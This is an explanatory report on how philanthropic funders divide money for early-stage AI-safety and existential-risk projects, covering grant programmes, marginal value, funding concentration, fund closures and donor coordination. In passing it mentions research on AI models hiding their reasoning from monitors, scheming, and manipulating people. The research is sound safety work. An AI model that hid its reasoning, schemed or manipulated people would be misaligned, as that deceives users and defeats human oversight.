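# How funders divide responsibility for early-stage existential-risk and AI-safety projects

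## Who pays for these projects, and what does early-stage mean?

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Examples include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and artificial intelligence that people can no longer control. Donors concerned about these risks now give most of their money to reducing the risk from AI. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the area, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, compared with a little over $150 million for biosecurity by September, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

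AI safety projects include tests for dangerous abilities, research into how models work, policy proposals, and courses that bring people into the field. Few have customers. AI companies and some governments pay for part of the work, and philanthropists for much of the rest. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, offers a best guess that philanthropists had given under $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

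Projects get their money from a loose collection of foundations, advisers and small grant programmes, and no one assigns each donor a share of the responsibility. Which of these sources matter to a project depends on how big it has grown.

### From $25,000 to ten people

A hypothetical researcher thinks she can detect when an AI model is hiding its reasoning from the people monitoring it. She has no organisation and no results. She wants $25,000 for a few months' living costs and some computing time.

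A funder is whoever owns or controls the money, such as a wealthy couple or a foundation. An applicant will probably never speak to a funder, and will deal instead with a grantmaker, the person or organisation that finds and judges projects and decides, or advises on, where a funder's money goes. Grantmakers are scarce, and Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that AI safety has perhaps 30 to 60 of them worldwide.

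An intermediary often stands between funder and project: a pooled fund, a donor adviser, an incubator or a grant platform. She might first try BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest last updated on 1 November, gives the terms. BlueDot's Rapid Grants stop at $20,000, slightly less than she needs. Its Career Transition Grants, which are open to her if she is moving into the field full time, generally start at $20,000 and take 12 days on average. BlueDot itself received $25.6 million from Coefficient over three years, so her first grant may well be money that has already passed through two grantmakers.

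Her other quick route is a regrantor, a person who receives a budget from a funder and makes grants on their own judgement. Manifund, a platform where anyone can post a proposal in public, runs the best-known regranting programme. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each on average. One grant much like hers went to Joseph Bloom, who had been working alone for six months and got $25,000 in July 2023 to continue for another six (Manifund, 2026). He used it to release a software library for studying the inner workings of models, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

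If the idea works and she wants to hire two people, she now needs something like $200,000. She can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund after it closed in August 2026. The fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. She can also apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants, or to Lightcone Commons, a newer programme in which several funders give through a common round. The research group Timaeus started at about this size, with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. It later merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

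A ten-person organisation needs still more, perhaps $2 million a year, though that is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, launched with eight people in May 2023 and had $2 million from SFF and Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) before regrantors added $335,000. Funding at this size depends less on applications. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation find most of their grantees themselves, and Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered. Coefficient runs open calls but also starts many grants from its own research. Our researcher now needs these funders to have heard of her, which is one reason BlueDot offers its seed grantees introductions to Coefficient and Longview.

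She might also have met the largest grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, at the beginning. Coefficient first funded the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, with a $250,000 grant in 2019. MATS was then a side project of some students, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and it ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now employs a few dozen people. Funders chose all these stories as their best cases, so we can't tell from them how often a $25,000 grant leads to anything.

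"Early-stage" here means a person, team or new organisation seeking its first outside money, or an existing one trying something new. Funders use the same stage names for very different amounts. A BlueDot "seed" grant runs from $20,000 to $200,000. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, uses "pre-seed" for amounts starting at $200,000 and "seed" for $2 million to $20 million. An applicant and a funder could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on what "seed funding" means. Grant size is also a poor guide to a project's stage, since Resolution was a new organisation when it got its $160 million.

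### What the next dollar buys

Return to the researcher at the point where she asks for $150,000. Suppose a grantmaker could count the good she would do in points.

| Part of the budget | What it buys | Points | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $25,000 | A test of the idea | 100 | 4 |
| Next $50,000 | An assistant and more computing | 100 | 2 |
| Next $75,000 | A second hire | 75 | 1 |

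The whole plan yields 275 points, or about 1.8 per $1,000. That average is above the grantmaker's funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar a funder will accept, which is 1.5 points per $1,000. But the marginal value, the good each additional dollar adds, is only 1 point per $1,000 for the last $75,000. That money would do more good elsewhere, so the grantmaker offers only the first $75,000.

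Room for more funding is how much more money a project could use well at a given time. She has room for $75,000 at a bar of 1.5 and for the full $150,000 at a bar of 0.9. Two grantmakers with different bars can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether she is short of money.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another grantmaker would have paid the first $25,000 anyway. Then the first grantmaker can claim only 40 of her project's 100 points. But if the other grantmaker would have paid, it now has $25,000 to spend elsewhere. At the same bar of 1.5 points per $1,000, that money buys 37.5 points, or 22.5 after multiplying by 60%. The grant therefore adds 62.5 points, which is 2.5 per $1,000 instead of 4.

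Nobody has such a table, but grantmakers do reason this way. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the aim is to equalise marginal returns, so if an extra dollar does more good in one fund than another, money should move until the difference disappears. He also says that many of Coefficient's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar, because its staff had to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams and posts as lukeprog (2026), explained that a group can perform well and still have a funding gap because its next dollar falls below Coefficient's bar. The group may also have acquired room for more funding since Coefficient last looked.

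The margin also differs between donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) told prospective donors that the organization could typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. The estimate was also a pitch to donors, but its logic is sound, because Good Ventures had already funded much of what it liked, while 4-point work outside its scope remained unfunded.

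Manifund measures its results differently, treating later funding as a return on earlier funding. On that measure, its $143,000 to Timaeus grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, though I would be wary of this number.

 It records what later grantmakers thought of the group, which is some way from how much risk the group removed.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Good Ventures is the funder and Coefficient Giving is the grantmaker, though people often speak of them as one body. Good Ventures is a private foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up in 2011. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that it has no staff of its own. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in June 2017 according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name from Open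 Philanthropy in November 2025.

Coefficient's staff investigate a project and recommend a grant, and a separate legal entity then awards it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation among these entities, along with a public charity, a social welfare organisation and various donor-advised funds. Good Ventures and Coefficient share leaders. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs Coefficient's grantmakers, and Moskovitz, Berger and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld also sit on it. Good Ventures sometimes turns down a recommendation, and Coefficient then offers the project to other donors it advises. Those donors gave over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025.

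Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

### The main funders in late 2026

The giving figures below are in millions of dollars, come from Manifund's bulletin, and cover only AI safety. "Est." marks a guess, a plan or an extrapolation. Several of the organizations listed are intermediaries, but applicants deal with them as funders.

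| Name | Type | Source of money | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Typical grant | May anyone apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and donor adviser | Mainly Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 (est.) | $12,000 to $160m | Through open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 (est.) | Unpublished | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with its own funds | Major donors | 60 | 200 (est.) | Unpublished | Only in calls; none open |
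| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | Unpublished; seeks no donations | 30 | 100 (est.) | $100,000 to $15m | By email, rarely with success |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | Over a dozen donors | Unknown | 100 (est.) | $100,000 to $2m in its 2026 call | No; that call has closed |
| SFF | Joint grant rounds | Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz from 2026 | 35 | 64 | About $550,000 on average in 2026 | Yes |
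| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds | Tallinn, Moskovitz, smaller funds and donors | 0 | 45 (est.) | Unpublished | Yes |
| AISTOF | Pooled fund | Several donors | 15 (est.) | 40 (est.) | About $100,000 on average via Manifund | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 (est.) | Up to $1m in its latest joint call | Only in calls; none open |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation with grant programmes | Coefficient and others | Near 0 | 11 (est.) | $100 to $200,000 | Yes |
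| GTR AI Safety Fund | Foundation programme | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | Unknown | 10 (est.) | Unpublished | Yes |
| Manifund | Grant platform with regrantors | Individual donors and funds | 6 | 8 (est.) | Up to $500,000 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund | Public donations | 1.2 | 4 (est.) | $10,000 to $150,000 | Yes |

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. Tallinn, SFF's original funder, co-founded Skype. SFF divides its money through the S-process, in which evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each project and software allocates the money. SFF's $64 million total excludes three smaller themed rounds. Lightcone's $45 million covers only its first round, and a second was due to close in mid-December.

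The right-hand column matters most to a beginner. The rows for funders that take applications from anyone, year-round, add up to about $142 million of expected giving in 2026, under a tenth of the total. Coefficient's open calls considerably expand access to funding. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint open call with Macroscopic, also offered around $10 million for work on how middle-sized countries can help make AI safe. It closed on 23 October.

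Some of the estimates are very uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) extrapolated from a running total on Longview's website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling the half-year rise gives about $354 million. Manifund's bulletin bases its $40 million estimate for AISTOF on private communications, while Manifund's own grants database, *Trace*, lists $25 million for the same year. *Trace* describes such totals as best guesses.

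The OpenAI Foundation's figure needs the most care. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and Manifund's $250 million figure builds on that. The programme covers four areas: biological defence, cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. Only the last is AI safety in the narrow sense, and by November the foundation had not published a list of grantees that would show that area's share of the money.

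Coefficient's 2025 figure also differs by source. Manifund got $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a different selection of work. The public lists are incomplete and omit the Resolution grant.

### How much comes from one place

The 2025 column totals about $566 million, of which Coefficient's $409 million is 72%. The 2026 column totals about $1,852 million, of which Coefficient's $1 billion is 54%. Coefficient's giving has more than doubled, but its share has fallen, largely because the OpenAI Foundation arrived and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis grew.

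Some money is counted twice, but at most $16 million, which is under 1% of the total. Coefficient helps fund BlueDot's grants, AISTOF had put $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and about $2 million left over from the Long-Term Future Fund appears in both the Lightcone and Transformative AI Fund rows.

The less certain estimates matter more. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation raises Coefficient's share to 62%, while using the higher figure for Longview lowers it to 50%. The table also leaves out AI companies' own safety research, government programmes and some smaller donors, and Coefficient's "over $1 billion" has no upper limit. A fair estimate of Coefficient's share for 2026 is half to three-fifths. The figures are largely commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money over two or three years.

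One can also count by donor instead of by grantmaker. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main round and pledged about $5 million to Lightcone's first round. Adding those sums to Coefficient's billion brings his share to about 56%, though a little of that billion may come from other donors. He and Tallinn supplied all the money in SFF's main round, so two rows that look like separate sources get much of their money from the same two people.

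Those fortunes may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and donors from the AI companies clearly do. The field has suddenly lost a large funder before, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with its founder's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022.

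## How do funders divide the work today?

Coefficient Giving could easily afford to fund every small AI safety project, but it leaves many of them to other funders, partly because of the number of grants it would have to make. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants average about $3,200, and Coefficient would need to make over 300,000 grants of that size to give away $1 billion. When EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), launched its newest fund, it argued that large funders can rarely evaluate small grants or reply within weeks.

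Funders divide the work most clearly by size. They also differ in speed, subject, region, who can apply and which types of legal entity they can fund. Some recipients, especially policy groups, also have to be careful about whose money they accept.

### A programme for almost every sum

The table below lists the main programmes for people starting something new. Most of the terms come from BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on Project Tailwind. Manifund's bulletin supplies the Transformative AI Fund's response time and the figure for Halcyon Futures, an incubator that also makes grants.

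| Programme | Amount | What it pays for | Stated decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | A test, an event, some computing time | About 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | One person's full-time move into the field | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | The first 6 to 12 months of a project or organisation | About 4 weeks |
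| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000, rarely over $300,000 | New projects by individuals or organisations | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |
| Halcyon seed grants | Up to $3m | New nonprofits | Unpublished |
| Tailwind pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months of testing an idea and building a team | No fixed time |
| Tailwind seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months of launch and growth | No fixed time |
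| Tailwind scale | $20m to over $200m | A large new organisation, or a proven one growing | No fixed time |

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched on 9 September 2026, covers the top of this ladder. Would-be founders submit an idea, and an automatic filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-written. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission. It asks promising candidates for a proposal, may invite the strongest straight to a short pitch meeting, and aims to decide soon afterwards. Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity, and a team whose idea is working can ask for seed money after three months. Coefficient is also setting up a network of talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

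In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, which left individuals with few places to apply for small grants. BlueDot Impact has since filled much of that gap with its rapid grants. According to its *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, it had made only 77 awards, mostly to its own course participants and facilitators, when it decided to expand the program. By late November 2026, its *Rapid Grants* put the total at 1,362 awards worth $4.3 million.

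The programmes for slightly larger sums are much smaller than the table suggests. BlueDot had made 19 seed grants totalling $1.5 million by late November. The Transformative AI Fund opened with about $0.9 million, enough for perhaps 11 grants of $80,000. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was more than 60 times the size of those two sums combined.

A three-person group that has spent its first year's money, needs $300,000 and doesn't want to grow quickly is probably in the most awkward position. BlueDot funds only a project's first months, and Tailwind wants founders who plan to scale. The group would have to look to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or Lightcone Commons, which both make grants of this size. So at every grant size, applicants have at least one funder to approach. They are more likely to fail because the programme that fits their budget excludes their subject,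 country or legal status, or doesn't take applications.

### Speed, applications and subject

Small grants are usually faster. BlueDot's rapid grants take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide, while Coefficient can take up to three months to decide on applications to its open calls. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. In the meantime, SFF's members can make speculation grants, which are fast grants that one person approves outside the round.

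But a large grant can be fast too if the grantmaker already wants the project. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he is setting up. BlueDot takes about as long to decide on a career grant, which averages about $63,000. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, roughly the Nobel Prize of mathematics, so few applicants can expect the same treatment.

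Open applications create a lot of review work for funders. Grantmaking.ai, a new initiative at Manifund, ran an open round in 2026 with $1 million to give. It received 581 applications and funded 33 of them, or about 6%, at an average of $30,303. The Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so it avoids this work. It gave more than $30 million to more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months, or roughly $2 million each.

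EA Funds accepts this drawback because open applications find projects that nobody at a funder had thought to ask for. A funder that works by invitation can find projects only through its existing contacts. Tailwind falls between the two methods because Coefficient publishes a list of organisations it would like to exist but tells founders to pitch something better if they have it.

Some grantmakers specialise by subject. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes five grants totalling about $1.16 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Three of them paid for better tests of AI models, largely for governments' use. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether models will manipulate people. The EU AI Office must enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity to write the tests itself.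 Founders Pledge considered the topic neglected because Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a separate capability. Good Ventures also leaves work for other funders by declining to fund certain subjects.

### Country, legal form and reputation

Astralis concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI, and its joint call with Macroscopic for work on middle-sized countries is part of the same effort. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India. A beginner in Bangalore therefore can't use BlueDot's programme, the fastest in the field, and Astralis, the funder that knows her region best, works by invitation. She could try the fund of the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin, which accepts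 applications year-round, has no geographic focus and aims to give a first response within 21 days.

Legal form matters because charities find it easier to fund other charities. Coefficient will fund a for-profit only if it is a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. Even then, it expects the process to be slower and more complicated. It offers to refer other promising companies to private investors. Founders who want an ordinary company can try Surplus, an incubator that Manifund helps to run, which offers software startups seed money and three months of advice. In *Find funding fast*, its organiser reported raising $1.5 million for the first group.

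When Coefficient invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it and Good Ventures now keep none of the shares by default. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity, which buys mosquito nets, will receive the shares. According to Manifund, Coefficient does this because it also funds AI policy work and doesn't want a financial interest in companies that such policy would affect.

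Policy groups have the same worry about their donors. A think tank that calls for binding rules on AI companies is easy to dismiss if one of those companies, or someone who owns shares in a rival, pays its salaries. Astralis designed its fund to address this problem. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its pool. Its grantees can therefore truthfully say that this part of their income is independent of the industry.

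That restriction will probably matter more over time, because employees of AI companies are among the field's most likely new donors. A policy group could run short of money it can use even if total giving doubles. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* already called American policy advocacy underfunded in 2025. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, so the public can't see how much of this work those funds support.

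Funders also protect their reputations. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher after learning of public statements he had made that it found objectionable. He kept an earlier speculation grant, which SFF had already paid. Lightcone Commons complains that funders in general police their grantees' associations to protect their image. It runs a rival method of giving, so it has an interest in saying this, but the SFF case at least shows that a grant can depend on a researcher's public statements as well as his work.

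### Coefficient passes its career grants to BlueDot

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, began its career programme in 2020 to pay for graduate study. It later widened the programme to cover unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career. It said at the time that its view of graduate study had not changed and that grants for degrees would remain a large fraction of the total.

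Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* was open to people from any country and at any career stage who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. Applicants wrote a proposal of at most 250 words, and Coefficient aimed to answer within six weeks.

The hand-over took about four months. In May 2026 BlueDot launched its own career grants, and the two organisations began evaluating Coefficient's applicants together, though Coefficient still made the final decisions. On 4 September Coefficient closed its programme, began sending applicants to BlueDot and gave it a grant to support the work. By late November BlueDot had made 84 career grants totalling $5.3 million.

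Applicants now get an answer in about two weeks instead of six. BlueDot Impact also meets regularly with its grantees and asks for weekly progress updates. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* sets narrower terms. The work must be full-time and concern AI safety or biosecurity, and the list of barred countries applies. BlueDot will generally not pay for a master's degree or a PhD.

That last rule is a large change. Of the four past recipients Coefficient showcases, only Bryce Cai, who took a few months to move into the field from a biology startup, clearly fits the new programme. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree at University College London and now checks AI models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu put one of his two grants towards a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge. Under BlueDot's rules, both would have needed an exception for those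 grants. Robi Rahman, who studied AI part-time for four months while finishing a degree, would have been limited to a rapid grant of up to $20,000.

BlueDot's explanation is that for most people a degree isn't the most direct route to useful work. That is easier to accept if one expects powerful AI within a few years, as Coefficient's leaders increasingly do, because a PhD student who starts now would finish around 2030. But Coefficient built the programme on a different judgement. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety work, paused its PhD fellowships for a review. Prospective doctoral students lost two sources of funding within a few months, and there is no sign that the two organisations had discussed it.

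BlueDot also applies a less strict test of need than Coefficient, which warned that it might turn down good candidates who had found equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot asks only what its money would change, such as whether the applicant could start sooner or be more ambitious.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

For years, individuals with unusual ideas usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. It took applications year-round, and its managers were mostly researchers and organisers who judged grants in their spare time. They announced in August 2026 that they were closing it.

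The fund had shrunk well before then. According to Manifund's bulletin, the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and the number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. So the closure itself removed little funding.

The fund's outgoing lead, speaking personally, said the fund was less badly needed than in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, because other funders now run large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and training.

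Another reason was that CEA, the charity that housed the fund, often found it hardest to make the grants that most excited the managers. These included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to political advocacy. They took a disproportionate amount of time and put CEA at legal or reputational risk, and the lead had begun to avoid considering some of them. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

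The managers also had other jobs, whereas CEA's grantmaking works best with full-time staff who can get through many small applications. The fund had relied on the idea that people who spend most of their week doing research or running organisations make better judges. Its lead doubted that full-time grantmaking would give anyone a deep understanding of the field, and several managers thought their main jobs did more good. Some will keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which currently supports only projects it finds itself.

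EA Funds has reached almost the opposite conclusion. It credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time manager and her team, and it hired Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at Astralis, to do the same for AI. Both views are plausible. A part-time expert may recognise a good research idea that a full-time generalist would miss, but an applicant choosing between a grant and a job offer also needs someone available to reply promptly. The new fund's results don't yet show which view is right. Nearly three months after its launch, it had published no grants, and it had promised its first quarterly report for the end of the year.

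The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers reasoned that donors had trusted their judgement in particular, so they kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects. Most of that was to go through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million became seed money for the Transformative AI Fund. One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, also runs Lightcone Commons. To avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone Commons waived its usual 5% fee, which would have been about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that went into the round.

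They retired the name for a similar reason. The lead thought that the fund's track record belonged to the people who had made its decisions, and that a new team should earn its own.

The Transformative AI Fund keeps its predecessor's most useful feature, an application form that anyone can use at any time. It supports technical research, AI governance, training and forecasting, and makes a few grants on subjects such as whether AI systems might be sentient. It is working on the assumption that the field will soon have more money than its organisations can use. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, and it does not plan to give anyone more than about $1 million.

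The new fund also remains part of CEA. The old fund's lead objected to CEA's caution, but only as a matter of preference, so he did not think that staying in CEA would be a problem for the new team. The new fund still covers unusual grants, such as those to individuals and companies, and EA Funds and CEA are working on procedures to make them easier. An applicant with a legally awkward project could also try Lightcone Commons. It can pay individuals, companies, foreign groups and American social welfare organisations, which are allowed to lobby more freely than charities.

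### Who pays for work on other risks?

The Long-Term Future Fund had a broad remit, although most of its recent grants went to AI projects. Its successor will support biological and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them.

A second fund closed at almost the same time. Longview Philanthropy had run the Emerging Challenges Fund since August 2022 to let anyone support work on risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 donors contributed, and the fund granted more than $3.5 million in total, under $1 million a year. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview explained that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, which it would rather give to its major donors. It referred the public to the Risks and Resilience Fund run by Giving What We Can, a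 charity that encourages donations, though Longview had not evaluated that fund in depth. Some of that fund's past grants had gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

These losses hardly matter for new biosecurity projects, which are better off at an early stage than they were two years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its open call for programmes and events also includes biosecurity. BlueDot accepts biosecurity applications for all its grants, and in November it was advertising ten projects for people to take on with seed money, all of them in biosecurity. Halcyon also supports new biosecurity organisations.

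Nuclear work is in a weaker position. Longview entered 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers. It has helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy, and it runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund for donors who give more than $100,000. But a newcomer can't simply apply for this money, because Longview finds most of its grantees itself. BlueDot's programmes don't cover nuclear weapons, and Tailwind covers them only when AI is the source of the danger. The remaining options are Coefficient's broad call for events and programmes, its general application, and SFF's speculation grants.

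SFF's record is not encouraging for such an applicant. It recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. According to an outside tally that sorted recipients by their website descriptions, roughly $29.4 million of that went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and $161,000 to all other catastrophic risks combined, including nuclear war. The last estimate has a wide margin of error, from $30,000 to $292,000, but its central figure is less than the largest seed grant BlueDot offers to a single project. SFF had spread its money more broadly in earlier rounds. In 2026 it added a separate climate change round of $2 million to $4 million, but it had announced no results by November.

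Early-stage biosecurity projects can apply to several funders, nuclear work has one main specialist funder that chooses its own grantees, and projects on supervolcanoes or on feeding people after a global disaster have almost no funders. None of these funders cites a shared decision to leave the other risks alone, though a funder could reasonably think AI deserves nearly all of the money. EA Funds lacked expertise, Longview wanted to free up staff time, and SFF's result came from its evaluators' separate preferences.

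### How much of the division did funders agree on?

Funders make agreements with each other, usually in pairs. Coefficient and BlueDot worked together for months before one took over from the other. Astralis and Macroscopic ran a joint call. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, Grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so an applicant to one may hear from several funders. Its participants also have a standing agreement on how to share a project's cost.

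Most of the dividing lines arose without funders needing to consult one another. Charity law explains much of the split between nonprofits and companies. BlueDot's list of barred countries depends on where it can send money, and Astralis's refusal of industry money is its own policy. Which funders read unsolicited proposals depends on staff time.

*We're building Grantmaking.ai* (April 2026) says that every funder works out the same facts about a project from scratch, while experienced grantmakers share their opinions only in private conversations. It also says that applicants fill in five slightly different forms, and that outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will run out of money within three months unless it gets $30,000. The article promotes a solution, so it may exaggerate the problem, but funders who had agreed on how to divide the work would rarely need to be told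 which projects the others had funded.

What happens when a funder leaves an area is perhaps the best test of whether the division of work is planned, since a planned system would arrange for someone to take over. Coefficient came closest to this when it stopped making career grants. It chose and funded a successor and redirected the applicants, but support for graduate study mostly ended. The Long-Term Future Fund looked after its existing applicants and helped a narrower fund start. Longview gave its donors the name of another fund.

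In January 2022 there were serious talks about closing the Long-Term Future Fund and having another organisation take over its main functions. Nearly three years later, the fund was still running and many of the proposed replacements had never appeared.

On this evidence, the division results mostly from funders' separate decisions, along with a growing number of bilateral agreements. Coefficient comes closest to acting as a planner. Tailwind is a serious effort to list what the field lacks and find people to build it, but its list covers only gaps in AI that Coefficient's own staff have noticed. The risk of a funding gap is greatest where several funders withdraw from the same area for unrelated reasons, as they did with doctoral study, because each can reasonably assume that the others are still funding it.

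## Who pays when two funders want the same project?

A project can also go unfunded when two funders both want it, because each knows the other would probably pay and has something else it would like to fund. GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when it was advising both Good Ventures and many smaller donors on gifts to the same few charities, and called it the "giver's dilemma."

In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either finds out that the other plans to pay, they do best to give the charity nothing and support something else. This gives both donors a reason to wait and no reason to be honest about their plans.

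### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, and both think the best project is a new research group that needs $100,000 and has no use for more. Alice's second choice is a training course, and Bob's is a conference. Each values the research group at 10 points, their own second choice at 6 and the other's second choice at 1. They care about what gets done, not who pays for it.

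| | Bob funds the group | Bob funds his conference |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the group | 10 each | Alice 11, Bob 16 |
| Alice funds her course | Alice 16, Bob 11 | 7 each |

If Alice pays for the group, she gets 10 points from it and 1 from Bob's conference. Bob gets the same 10 from the group and 6 from his conference. If both refuse to pay, the group gets nothing and each funder gets 7 points. So Alice would rather pay than let the group fail, but she would much prefer that Bob pay. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

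If the two donors can't communicate and neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, the stable outcome is for each to pay with 40% probability. Alice then expects 10.6 points whether she pays or not, so she can't do better by changing her decision. But there is a 36% chance that nobody funds a project both donors consider the best available, and a 16% chance that it gets twice what it needs.

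The two donors could instead each give $50,000 to the group and $50,000 to their own second choice. If half the money buys half the value, each gets 10 + 3 + 0.5, or 13.5 points. The two scores add up to 27, the same total as when one donor pays the whole bill, so sharing does no more good overall. But Alice now loses less by admitting an interest in the group, because she ends up 2.5 points below her best possible score instead of 5.

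Funders can still gain by hiding their interest in a project. If Alice can persuade Bob that she doesn't much like the research group, he will pay for all of it and she will get her 16 points.

The game itself doesn't favour an even split either. If Alice commits only $20,000, Bob does best to add the other $80,000, because he gets more from a dollar given to the group than from one given to his conference. The same is true of any other division, so the donors need a convention. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, described one for people who share a goal but can't coordinate, in which each of n people does 1/n of the work.

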